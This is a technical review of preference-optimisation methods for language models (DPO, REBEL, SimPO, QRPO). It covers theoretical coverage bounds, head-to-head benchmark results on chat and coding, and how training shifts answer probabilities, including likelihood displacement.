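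The reward differences are enough to find these numbers. They imply that each answer should be e (about 2.7) times as likely as the next one down, and only one set of four probabilities has those ratios and sums to one.

If the dataset contains only the two best answers, however, REBEL's loss is zero whenever the best is e times as likely as the second best. This is true whether the two together hold 88% of the probability, as they do at the optimum, or 1%, with the other 99% on the two worst answers. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem in DPO-style losses, which impose one constraint on two unknown probabilities. The pointwise regression, given the correct constant, fixes the two probabilities at 64.4% and 23.7%, and leaves undetermined only how the remaining 12% is split between the two worst answers.

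With m answers to a prompt, there are m absolute targets but only m − 1 independent differences. A relative signal therefore loses one number per prompt, which is half of the targets for a pair and an eighth for a group of eight answers.

The raw reward alone isn't enough to compute that number, because the target also depends on how the reference policy's other answers score. QRPO gets those scores from its reference answers. So part of QRPO's advantage over REBEL comes from this extra data, which REBEL could also use by pairing stored answers with reference samples.

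Fixing the constant also achieves much less in a language model than in the four-answer example. The 200-token answer above has a probability of e^(−160). Multiplying that by 4.1 still leaves almost all of the policy's probability unaccounted for, and QRPO's targets do not determine where it goes. Matrenok and colleagues say that absolute targets direct probability towards higher-reward samples and prevent drift towards text outside the data, but this is true only if the network generalises correctly from the stored answers to similar ones.

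A method can also determine the constant without absolute rewards. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to an oversimplified regulariser in DPO's loss. Restoring the full regulariser gives all unlabelled answers the same fixed probability ratio, which serves as a baseline for the labelled ones. Computing the full regulariser exactly requires going through every possible answer, so the practical method approximates it.

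### What coverage theory proves

Coverage describes how well the training data represent the answers a policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to compare DPO with online reinforcement learning based on the same preferences. They assume that the stored answers come from the reference policy. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a finite number C such that no policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does.

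Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs this condition, because without it a policy can fit the data well and still do arbitrarily badly on the KL-regularised objective. When the condition holds, DPO falls short of the optimal policy by at most the order of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit rewards on the training distribution.

The bound is useless at the scale of a language model. The condition covers even a policy that always gives the same answer, so C must be at least as large as the number of possible answers. There are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens, so ε would have to be below roughly 10^(−940) for the bound to be informative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem identifies a weakness in DPO but does not predict how often it matters in practice.

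The proof that DPO can fail uses three answers, and the reference policy gives only the first two. Suppose a policy's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by a small amount e. Leaving aside a detail about the partition function, their probabilities then add up to exp(−e/β). The third answer gets the rest, which is 9.5% when e = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy gives that answer zero probability.

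A real language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so the penalty is finite, but it can still be large. If the reference probability of the third answer were 10^(−100), that answer alone would add about 2.2 to the weighted KL penalty, more than twice the full range of a quantile reward.

The example also applies to absolute rewards. Song and colleagues assume that the implicit rewards match the true ones in absolute terms, which a small loss in the pointwise regression would establish. Knowing the constant therefore does not remove the need for coverage, but it limits the damage. Under an absolute fit, the third answer's share shrinks to zero as the error does, while a policy that fits only the difference between the first two answers can give the third almost any share without any error.

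### Why online training needs less

Online reinforcement learning needs only a weaker condition because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. If the reward model's scores stay between −R' and R', the optimised policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R'/β. The reference policy then has to cover only policies within that bound.

This condition can still be demanding. With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence limit is 20. A policy within that limit could make an answer about e^40, or 2 × 10^17, times as likely as before, and give it half of the total probability. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is bounded, and they leave open whether their condition is necessary for online training.

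In the theorem, online training has the advantage because it controls the policy's drift. It collects no new judgements, and its reward model is trained on the same fixed preferences that DPO uses. Raheja and Pochhi instead attribute the advantage to exploration, since online methods can find good answers that the dataset lacks. They also define partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone, which Song and colleagues conjecture is not enough.

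Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples to DPO's loss. This method, HyPO, generates text during training but needs no reward model. On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate against human summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

The lower divergence agrees with the theory. The gain in quality is weaker evidence, because Gao and colleagues reported 53.7% for ordinary DPO with a same-sized model in a similar set-up. Song and colleagues also note that HyPO still does worse than PPO, which suggests that controlling drift accounts for only part of the benefit of online training.

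### How generalisation fills the gaps

A network assigns probabilities through features that answers share, so it doesn't have to learn each answer's probability separately. If it did, these results would make offline training look hopeless. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where only the first two appear in the data. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The published weights give the unseen answer the lowest reward, which contradicts the paper's text. Swapping the weights gives the intended example, with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

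The second answer's features lie exactly halfway between those of the first and third, so a model that learns that the second scores 4.5 more than the first must predict that the third scores 4.5 more than the second. If the three answers start with equal probability and β is 1, the optimal policy gives the unseen third answer a probability of 98.9%, and the preferred answer in the stored pair falls from 33% to 1.1%. It can therefore be correct for both stored answers to lose probability, but the same pattern would appear if the probability had moved to nonsense.

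Song and colleagues tested both possibilities in simulation. The first simulation used 100 answers described by 16 features, with preference pairs drawn only from the first 50. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the best answer, which was not in the data, more likely and the preferred answers less likely. The second ran DPO on 500 answers with no shared features and data on only half of them. Probability again moved to unseen answers, but the data gave no information about which of those were good.

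The linear example works because the features are exactly right and two answers are enough to learn their weights. A network's features are unknown and change during training, so we can't tell from the theory which of the two simulations a real training run resembles.

### What REBEL's guarantee requires

REBEL's error bound depends on how well the data cover one chosen comparison policy, rather than every policy. Suppose the base distribution is the reference policy, and the comparison policy is the optimal one for quantile rewards at β = 0.1. The comparison policy makes no answer more than ten times as likely as the reference policy does, so the coverage constant is 10 rather than 10^470.

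REBEL's requirement is much milder because the method draws one answer in each pair from the current policy, so the data always include the kind of text that the policy produces. Gao and colleagues show that another source can replace these samples if it covers the current policy, but the bound then gains an extra factor equal to the largest ratio of the current policy's probability for an answer to the new source's.

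This factor can get very large, as in Gao and colleagues' own Llama-3 experiment, which replaced the fresh sample with the worst of five sampled answers. They say this choice still covers the current policy, which is technically correct, but an answer at the 99th percentile of reward is 20 million times less likely to be the worst of five than to appear in a single draw. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for this set-up, although the wide reward gaps helped in practice.

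### Fitting rewards first or preferences directly

Distilled DPO and reinforcement learning fit a reward model to the preferences before training the policy. The alternative is to fit the policy to the preferences directly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that both approaches match the optimal policy's performance if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the optimal policy.

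Online optimisation and DPO can produce different policies when either the policy or the reward model is too limited. If the reward model is accurate but the policy network is too small to represent the optimum, online optimisation searches for the best policy the network can represent, while DPO searches for the one that best predicts the stored labels, which may be different. If the reward model is the limited one, its errors carry over into online training, and DPO has the advantage because it does not use a reward model.

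Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives a more exact equivalence. If optimisation is exact, running DPO over the policies that are optimal for any set of candidate reward functions gives the same result as fitting the reward first. If one approach does better, the cause must therefore be different model classes, imperfect optimisation or different data.

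This is compatible with Song and colleagues' counterexample, where the policies that make DPO fail have unbounded implicit rewards. Kang excludes those policies by assuming that the candidate rewards are bounded, which limits how far any candidate policy can move from the reference. DPO's loss does not enforce that limit on a real network.

Kang also separates two goals that need very different amounts of data. Under existing guarantees, the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes twice as much data. Kang proves that if the goal is only to identify the best answer to each prompt, the expected loss of reward shrinks exponentially, so each halving takes a fixed number of additional comparisons. The contrast is milder in the first pair above, where it takes about 75 votes to establish which answer is better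 and about 420 to roughly estimate the gap.

The exponential rate requires that the best answer to every prompt beat all others by at least a fixed margin. This rarely holds for language, because changing a comma in the best answer gives another that is almost equally good. Kang treats such differences as too small for users to notice, but the proof still depends on the margin. The result also concerns the answer that the learned reward ranks first, so it applies to systems that score several candidates and return the highest-scoring one. The slower rate applies to a model that samples a single answer, because its output depends on the whole distribution.

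## Head-to-head tests of DPO, REBEL, SimPO and QRPO

Theory does not settle how well a network generalises from stored answers, so the choice between these losses depends on how they perform in training. Most published comparisons come from researchers who developed one of the methods. Matrenok and colleagues developed QRPO, but they trained all four methods under the same protocol. The earlier REBEL and SimPO papers each compared their own method with DPO and other baselines.

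### Early results for REBEL and SimPO

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. GPT-4 compared 600 of each model's summaries with the human ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won, by model size in parameters.

| Method | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
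| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | not tested |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

REBEL's win rate was about 3 points higher than PPO's at the two smaller model sizes. With 600 summaries, the standard error of a single run's win rate is about 2 points, so this lead is modest. At the largest size, Gao and colleagues copied PPO's score from another paper, so the near tie is between results from two separate experiments.

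Iterative DPO uses the same sampling loop as REBEL but finished 7 to 8 points behind it. This result is better evidence for using the size of the reward gap than REBEL's lead over ordinary DPO, because ordinary DPO trained without fresh samples. However, the printed loss for iterative DPO multiplies the log-sigmoid by the sign of the reward gap, whereas the sign belongs inside the sigmoid. On pairs whose first answer is worse, the printed loss pushes the model harder as it gets the order right, whereas DPO's loss would push it less. This is probably an error in the printed formula, but if the code contained it too, the baseline was not really DPO.

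For chat, Gao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2 for a Llama-3-8B model trained with REBEL. They got much higher scores with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a test where DPO and the first iteration of REBEL used the same pairs, scored by ArmoRM. DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 44.9%, and one iteration of REBEL raised it to 48.3%. DPO and REBEL were nearly equal on raw win rate (41.6% and 41.8%) and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries (34.0% and 34.5%).

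Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat DPO by larger margins, up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. The 6.4-point margin is for a Mistral base model, whose length-controlled win rate was 21.5% with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO. The margin was 5.3 points with Mistral 7B Instruct and 4.4 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, SimPO and DPO had identical scores with both Mistral models.

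The best SimPO model, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, while its starting model ranked 36th. These rankings are based on human votes, which few studies of these methods include. However, this result compares SimPO only with the starting model, not with DPO.

### Why authors' own baselines are weak evidence

Researchers have more reason to tune a method they are proposing than the baselines they compare it with. Matrenok and colleagues say that Meng and colleagues, who proposed SimPO, searched thoroughly for good baseline settings but still tried four times as many hyperparameters for SimPO as for DPO.

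The data can also matter more than the loss. Gao and colleagues note that DPO reaches a length-controlled win rate of about 28% when trained on UltraFeedback's original preferences. It reached 44.9% when trained on the starting model's own answers, labeled by ArmoRM. Changing the data therefore raised the win rate by about 17 points, while replacing DPO with REBEL raised it by 3.4.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even for the same model. For Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 before any further training, Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2, while Matrenok and colleagues report about 27%. This 10-point gap is larger than SimPO's best margin over DPO on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 does not prescribe how models sample their answers, so each research group chooses its own temperature and other settings.

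Software faults add to the problem. Matrenok and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, in a widely used training library. Under certain settings, the loss ignored the token that ends an answer, so models never learned to stop writing. Several libraries also combined gradients incorrectly when they split a batch into smaller parts. Such bugs can weaken the baselines in some groups' experiments but not others'.

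### The design of the four-way comparison

Matrenok and colleagues started from two models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through only the supervised stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. They trained each model on Magpie-Air and on UltraFeedback. The training answers were either those in the dataset, the best and worst of six answers generated by the model itself, or a random pair from those six. They tested each of these three sources with and without extra supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred answers, for a total of six data settings.

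Each setting had nine runs, one for each combination of three learning rates and three values of β. Each method was used to train 216 chat models (2 starting models × 2 datasets × 6 settings × 9 runs) and 9 coding models, for a total of 225.

The researchers saved five checkpoints from each run and scored them on held-out prompts. They used half of these prompts to choose the best of up to 270 checkpoints for each combination of method, model and dataset, and the other half to calculate the published reward scores. The split matters because, with so many candidates, the highest score on any one set of prompts is partly due to luck.

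The error estimates for the rewards come from sampling each model's answers three times. Matrenok and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training itself, so the estimates exclude random variation between training runs, such as from shuffling the data.

REBEL and QRPO used rewards from ArmoRM. ArmoRM scores also determined the preferred answer in most of the pairs for DPO and SimPO, so all four methods mostly relied on the same reward model, except in UltraFeedback's stored pairs, which kept their GPT-4 labels.

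An equal number of runs is fairer than the earlier practice, but it does not guarantee equally good tuning:

- QRPO's three KL weights came from the group's own preliminary experiments on another chat dataset, and the largest is only ten times the smallest.
- REBEL's three weights, which follow Gao and colleagues, are a factor of 100 apart, so a better value could easily lie between them.
- SimPO's margin γ stayed at 0.5 throughout. At β_S = 10, this requires the winner to lead by only 0.05 in average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues paired the same scale factor with a margin of 3 in one experiment, which requires a lead of 0.3.

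REBEL also ran for a single iteration. In the Llama-3 experiment by Gao and colleagues, a second iteration raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 50.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 34.5% to 30.4%, and a third improved neither. Running only one iteration may therefore have done little harm to REBEL's chat results. However, each of those iterations covered the whole dataset, and the frequent resampling in the summarisation test may help more.

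The comparison includes no human judgements. It also includes no online method, so it does not show how the four would compare with PPO or GRPO. QRPO is the only method tested that learns from single answers, so the results cannot separate the benefit of absolute rewards from that of the quantile conversion. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO because it has no open implementation, and KTO because it departs from the KL-regularised objective and had performed worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier tests.

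### Chat results

The first table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates as percentages. The first number in each cell is length-controlled and the second is raw.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 10.8 | 27.6 / 21.6 | 27.2 / 21.4 |
| DPO | 47.7 / 53.7 | 39.4 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 49.8 | 38.8 / 39.0 |
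| SimPO | 49.2 / 49.6 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 38.8 / 34.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 37.8 | 40.7 / 46.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 / 56.5 | 49.8 / 65.6 | 44.4 / 46.6 | 38.8 / 36.7 |

The second table gives average ArmoRM scores on held-out prompts from the training dataset, again with the length-controlled score first.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
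|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1518 / 0.1519 | 0.1294 / 0.1293 | 0.1598 / 0.1598 | 0.1348 / 0.1349 |
| DPO | 0.1904 / 0.1943 | 0.1493 / 0.1491 | 0.1898 / 0.1901 | 0.1465 / 0.1480 |
| SimPO | 0.1975 / 0.1976 | 0.1535 / 0.1539 | 0.1879 / 0.1884 | 0.1478 / 0.1472 |
| REBEL | 0.1889 / 0.1937 | 0.1488 / 0.1487 | 0.1884 / 0.1864 | 0.1466 / 0.1457 |
| QRPO | 0.2005 / 0.1972 | 0.1556 / 0.1504 | 0.1893 / 0.1886 | 0.1470 / 0.1469 |

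QRPO's clearest lead is with Llama on UltraFeedback, where its length-controlled win rate is about 10 points above those of DPO and REBEL and 2.8 points above SimPO's. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, QRPO leads SimPO by 1.4 points in one and 0.4 in another, and ties it in the third.

Gaps of one or two points are probably too small to rank the methods. Matrenok and colleagues report standard errors of 0.1 to 0.4 points for the length-controlled rates, compared with about 1.8 for most raw rates on the same 805 instructions. Cutting an error from 1.8 to 0.1 by adding data would take over 300 times as many instructions. Adjusting for length removes one source of variation but is unlikely to remove nearly all the variation, so the smaller errors probably understate the uncertainty.

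With Llama on UltraFeedback, QRPO's raw win rate is 65.6%, far above those of the other methods, including SimPO at 39.2%. It is also about 16 points above QRPO's own length-controlled rate, which suggests that its answers are long. The judge's bias toward longer answers therefore probably explains much of the raw lead.

With Mistral, the methods performed similarly, and the highest and lowest rewards on each measure differ by only 0.0013 to 0.0037. Of the eight Mistral comparisons in the tables, DPO came first in four, SimPO in two and QRPO in one, and all three tied in the other. The abstract's claim that QRPO "consistently achieves top performance" therefore depends on the Llama results. The Mistral results support only the weaker claim that QRPO performs about as well as the others.

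On the raw ArmoRM score, QRPO did not come first in any of the four combinations. SimPO scored highest with Llama, though its lead on Magpie-Air was negligible, and DPO scored highest with Mistral. This is unexpected because QRPO and REBEL train on the scores themselves, while DPO and SimPO use at most the information about which answer scored higher.

QRPO leads on the ArmoRM measure only after scores are adjusted for length. Matrenok and colleagues standardise each answer's score and length against the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. They then fit a separate line for each trained model, relating score to length, and subtract the length effect. This raises a model's average if it writes longer answers than the reference policy and its longer answers tend to score lower. For Llama on UltraFeedback, the adjustment raises QRPO from 0.1504 to 0.1556, putting it ahead of SimPO,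 whose score barely changes. The adjusted figure estimates how QRPO would score at the reference policy's answer length.

All four methods improved greatly on the starting models, and the differences between them were small by comparison. REBEL made the smallest gain in raw ArmoRM score in every combination, but still achieved 79% to 91% of the best method's gain.

Small differences in reward also do not reliably predict differences in win rate. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, DPO and REBEL have nearly identical length-controlled rewards (0.1465 and 0.1466), but DPO's length-controlled win rate is 7.3 points higher. ArmoRM and GPT-4 Turbo evidently score answers by different criteria, and the prompts differ too.

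The results only partly reproduce the earlier claims. Gao and colleagues found one iteration of REBEL 3.4 points better than DPO, but here DPO leads REBEL by 1.4 to 7.3 points in three of the four combinations of model and dataset and trails by 0.1 in the fourth. SimPO leads DPO by 7.6 points with Llama on UltraFeedback, more than Meng and colleagues reported, but by less than 2 points on Magpie-Air. SimPO has no lead over DPO with Mistral on UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues measured a 5.3-point lead with the same starting model and prompts from the same dataset, although they used a different model to rank the answers.

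### The settings that won

Each cell in the next table gives the source of the training answers and the value of β for the selected model. "SFT" means extra supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers came first. For SimPO, the cells give its scale factor β_S instead of β.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
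| DPO | SFT, stored; 0.01 | Best and worst of six; 0.01 | SFT, stored; 0.03 | SFT, best and worst of six; 0.03 |
| SimPO | SFT, stored; 10 | Best and worst of six; 2 | SFT, random pair; 10 | SFT, best and worst of six; 10 |
| REBEL | SFT, stored; 10⁻⁶ | Random pair; 10⁻⁶ | SFT, stored; 10⁻⁴ | SFT, random pair; 10⁻⁴ |
| QRPO | SFT, stored; 0.0003 | SFT, stored; 0.001 | SFT, stored; 0.0003 | Best and worst of six; 0.003 |

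The best source of training answers depended more on the dataset than on the method. Magpie-Air's answers come from a model stronger than either starting model, and seven of its eight winners trained on those stored answers after supervised fine-tuning. UltraFeedback's answers are weaker, and seven of its eight winners trained on the model's own answers. The exception there is QRPO with Llama, which is also QRPO's best result relative to the other methods.

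That result therefore reflects changes in both the loss and the data. Every method also ran in QRPO's winning setting, where QRPO beat REBEL on the same answers and ArmoRM rewards, with a raw score of 0.1504 against 0.1465. SimPO, which used UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels instead, had a higher raw score of 0.1535. As before, QRPO leads SimPO only after length adjustment, by 0.1556 to 0.1523.

Changing the data setting made more difference than changing the loss. With Llama on Magpie-Air, QRPO's raw score on the test prompts ranged from 0.1788 to 0.1972 across the six settings, a spread of 0.0184. The models selected for the four methods differed by only 0.0039. For a developer who picks a method from the results table but uses different data, the change in data could easily lower the score by more than the choice of method raises it.

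The usual practice of pairing the best sampled answer with the worst did not always work best. Without supervised fine-tuning, Llama trained with DPO scored 0.1774 on Magpie-Air validation prompts with random pairs and 0.1734 with best-worst pairs. In three of the 96 combinations of method, model, dataset and setting, training never improved on the starting model. These were SimPO with Llama on Magpie-Air's stored answers, and QRPO with Mistral on UltraFeedback in both settings with random pairs.

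Many of the best values of β were at the edge of the range tested. SimPO's best scale factor was the largest tested in three of the four combinations, and DPO and REBEL both performed best with their smallest KL weight on Llama. A wider search might have changed the ranking of methods with similar scores.

The selected KL weights are also so small that the trained models cannot have come close to the closed-form solution. With REBEL at β = 10⁻⁶, a difference of 0.01 between two ArmoRM scores gives a target log-ratio gap of 10,000. The policy must therefore stay near its starting point mainly because of the learning rate and the choice of checkpoint. Of the 16 selected checkpoints, 14 came from the first half of the single pass through the data.

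QRPO's two winning models on Magpie-Air used β = 0.0003 and a single reference answer per prompt, so each training answer counted only as a win or a loss. The target log-ratio was +8.1 for a win and −3,325 for a loss, which makes the initial training signal from a loss about 400 times as strong as from a win. The models therefore began by learning almost entirely from making losing answers less likely. Their good results are evidence that a simple comparison with the reference policy works, but not that finely graded absolute rewards help.

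### How many reference answers QRPO needs

In a separate experiment with Llama on Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues varied the number of reference answers per prompt. One or three gave nearly the best result when training used the stored answers, but the average reward kept rising with the number of references when training used the model's own answers.

The difference arises because the precision of an estimated quantile depends on where the answer falls in the reference distribution. For a typical answer from the reference policy, with a true quantile of 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 with one reference answer and 0.11 with 20. Answers from a stronger model lie near the top of the distribution. At a true quantile of 0.99, the standard deviation is already 0.1 with one reference answer, so a larger sample helps less.

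The KL weight β determined which source of answers was better. At β = 0.1, the model's own answers overtook the stored ones with relatively few references. At β = 0.003, the stored answers gave the highest reward in the experiment, and the model's own answers needed many references to come close. Using twenty references per prompt would require generating almost two million answers for Magpie-Air, compared with 98,000 for one reference per prompt.

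Matrenok and colleagues argue that the first case is closer to large training pipelines. They cite Llama 3, whose developers ran several rounds of DPO with a KL weight (β) of 0.1 and generated new answers with the latest model each time. However, all the QRPO experiments used a single round, and every QRPO chat model selected for the main comparison had a KL weight of 0.003 or less.

In early experiments, sampling the reference answers at a temperature below 1 made them less varied, and the trained models scored worse. The final experiments used a temperature of 1, which samples from the reference policy as the theory requires.

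### Coding results

Programming suits a method that learns from absolute rewards, because the share of tests passed is a natural score for a single program. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,641 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They first fine-tuned it on correct solutions, then sampled 20 programs per problem and grouped them at random into ten pairs. They used only this one data setting, so each method had nine runs.

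The table gives the average share of tests passed, with the standard deviation over three rounds of sampling. The validation problems were used to select the checkpoints, so scores on them are likely to be slightly too high.

| Model | Test problems | Validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% ± 0.5 | 20.6% ± 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions | 18.8% ± 1.1 | 21.5% ± 0.6 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 | 28.0% ± 3.7 |
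| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 | 30.1% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 | 31.7% ± 0.6 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 | 31.6% ± 2.0 |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on the test problems, but the two are level on the validation problems. Each set has only about 110 problems, so the choice of problems alone could move an average near 30% by up to about 4 points, which the errors in the table do not include. The differences between methods are somewhat more reliable than the individual scores because all the methods were tested on the same problems. QRPO's lead over DPO is still only weak evidence that it is better, but its lead over SimPO on the test problems is larger and harder to dismiss.

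Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to the signal lost in converting pass rates to preferences. REBEL's result does not fit that explanation well. REBEL trains on the difference between two pass rates, which holds more information than a preference, yet it scored 4.1 points below DPO on the test problems and 1.6 below on the validation problems. REBEL's coarse grid of KL weights may have hurt it here too.

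SimPO barely improved on the starting model on the test problems. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this to length normalisation, which Meng and colleagues designed for conversation. The lack of a reference policy may also have contributed, because without one SimPO does not adjust for how unusual a piece of code is. The fixed margin is another possible cause, and this experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

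QRPO also compared each sampled program with all 20 to compute its quantile. DPO, REBEL and SimPO used each program in only one pair, so they trained on ten of the 190 possible pairs. Part of QRPO's advantage in coding may come from its additional comparisons, and a pairwise method could use more of them by training on more pairs.

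## What trained models show about answer probabilities and length

Test scores rank trained models but don't show how training changed them. Researchers can measure answer probabilities and lengths directly to check whether absolute targets stop good answers from losing probability and whether length normalisation stops answers from growing long, as their advocates expect.

### Preferred answers that lose probability

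DPO and REBEL control only the gap between two log-ratios, so both answers in a pair can become less likely while the loss falls. Several research groups saw this in 2024, including Pal and colleagues, who linked it to pairs of answers with nearly identical wording. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss during training. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

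Earlier researchers attributed the fall in the preferred answers' probability to limited model capacity, multi-token answers, large training sets or the supervised stage before DPO. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to agree or disagree in a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives averages over ten prompts.

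| Model | Preferred and rejected replies | Preferred reply's probability before DPO | At its lowest during DPO | Replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

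The largest drop in the table is harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitals or spacing, so the size of a drop doesn't reliably show how harmful it is. The harmful drops occurred when the two replies had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues got similar results with IPO, and with models that had skipped the supervised stage.

### Why similar answers fall together

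A language model converts the text so far into a vector h, called a hidden embedding. It scores each possible next token by the inner product of h with that token's vector. When both answers are one token long, DPO moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also changes the score of every other token, by an amount that depends on how closely its vector aligns with that direction.

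In an invented example of this effect, the token vectors are one-dimensional and measure agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. The direction for preferring No over Never is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards agreement. Moving h by one unit in this direction raises the score of Yes by 1 and lowers the scores of No and Never by 1 and 2. If the starting probabilities are 85% for No, 10% for Yes and 5% for Never, they become 53%, 46% and 1%. No has become more likely relative to Never, as the loss requires, but the probability they both lost has gone to Yes. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps the preferred token, so displacement occurs only when the effect through h is stronger.

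For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings at each position. If H(y) is the sum of those embeddings over an answer, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = H(y_w) · H(y_l) − ‖H(y_w)‖²

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The derivation treats the embeddings as freely adjustable and sets a group of varying coefficients to one, so the prediction needs an experimental check. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate DPO model on each group. The preferred answers' probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a measure, did not predict the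 falls.

CHES scores partly reflect answer length. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. The rejected answer was often longer in pairs with high scores, and the preferred answer was often longer in pairs with low scores.

### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and labelled refusals as preferred, with a reward model breaking ties. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

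Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. The experiment shows that displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect, although its data contain unusually many near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction following that displacement is often benign there.

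The theory covers losses that depend on the difference between two log-probabilities, including REBEL's, and an extension covers SimPO. But these methods would not necessarily do equal damage on the refusal data. DPO initially pushes two refusals apart as hard as it would a refusal and a harmful answer, whereas REBEL would initially apply no push to the two refusals if the reward depended only on whether the model refused. REBEL loses this advantage if the reward model gives the two refusals very different scores for style.

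### QRPO's measured log-ratios

QRPO gives each answer its own target, and Matrenok and colleagues cite likelihood displacement as a reason to prefer it. They tracked the average log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers during training on stored pairs. With a KL weight β of 0.1, the average ended above zero for preferred answers and below zero for rejected ones, as their targets require.

The values for preferred answers first fell below zero, however. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this to the larger updates on rejected answers, which also lowered the preferred ones until the model learned to separate them. For the average quantile rewards in this dataset, 0.91 and 0.45, the initial push on a rejected answer is about 2.3 times as strong as on a preferred one. Pointwise training can therefore still suffer from the interference that Razin and colleagues describe. Unlike DPO's loss,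 though, QRPO's loss penalises a preferred answer for staying below its target.

At KL weights from 0.0001 to 0.01, both kinds of answer lost probability. Fitting the targets should produce this drop, because the threshold β log Z_q rises above 0.91 and the targets become negative.

| KL weight β | Average target log-ratio, preferred answers | Average target log-ratio, rejected answers | Measured direction |
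|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.4 | −3.2 | Preferred up, rejected down |
| 0.01 | −4.4 | −50 | Both down |
| 0.0003 | −292 | −1,825 | Both down |

On answers that the starting model had generated, the average log-ratio fell at every β tried from 0.0001 to 0.1. This is weak evidence about QRPO in particular, because any loss that changes the model will lower that average unless the model memorises particular training answers. Over the reference policy's own answers, the average log-ratio equals −KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ), which is never positive. The log-ratio can still rise for the best answers while the average falls. The best of six answers from the reference policy has an average quantile of 0.86, which at β = 0.1 gives a target log-ratio of +0.9.

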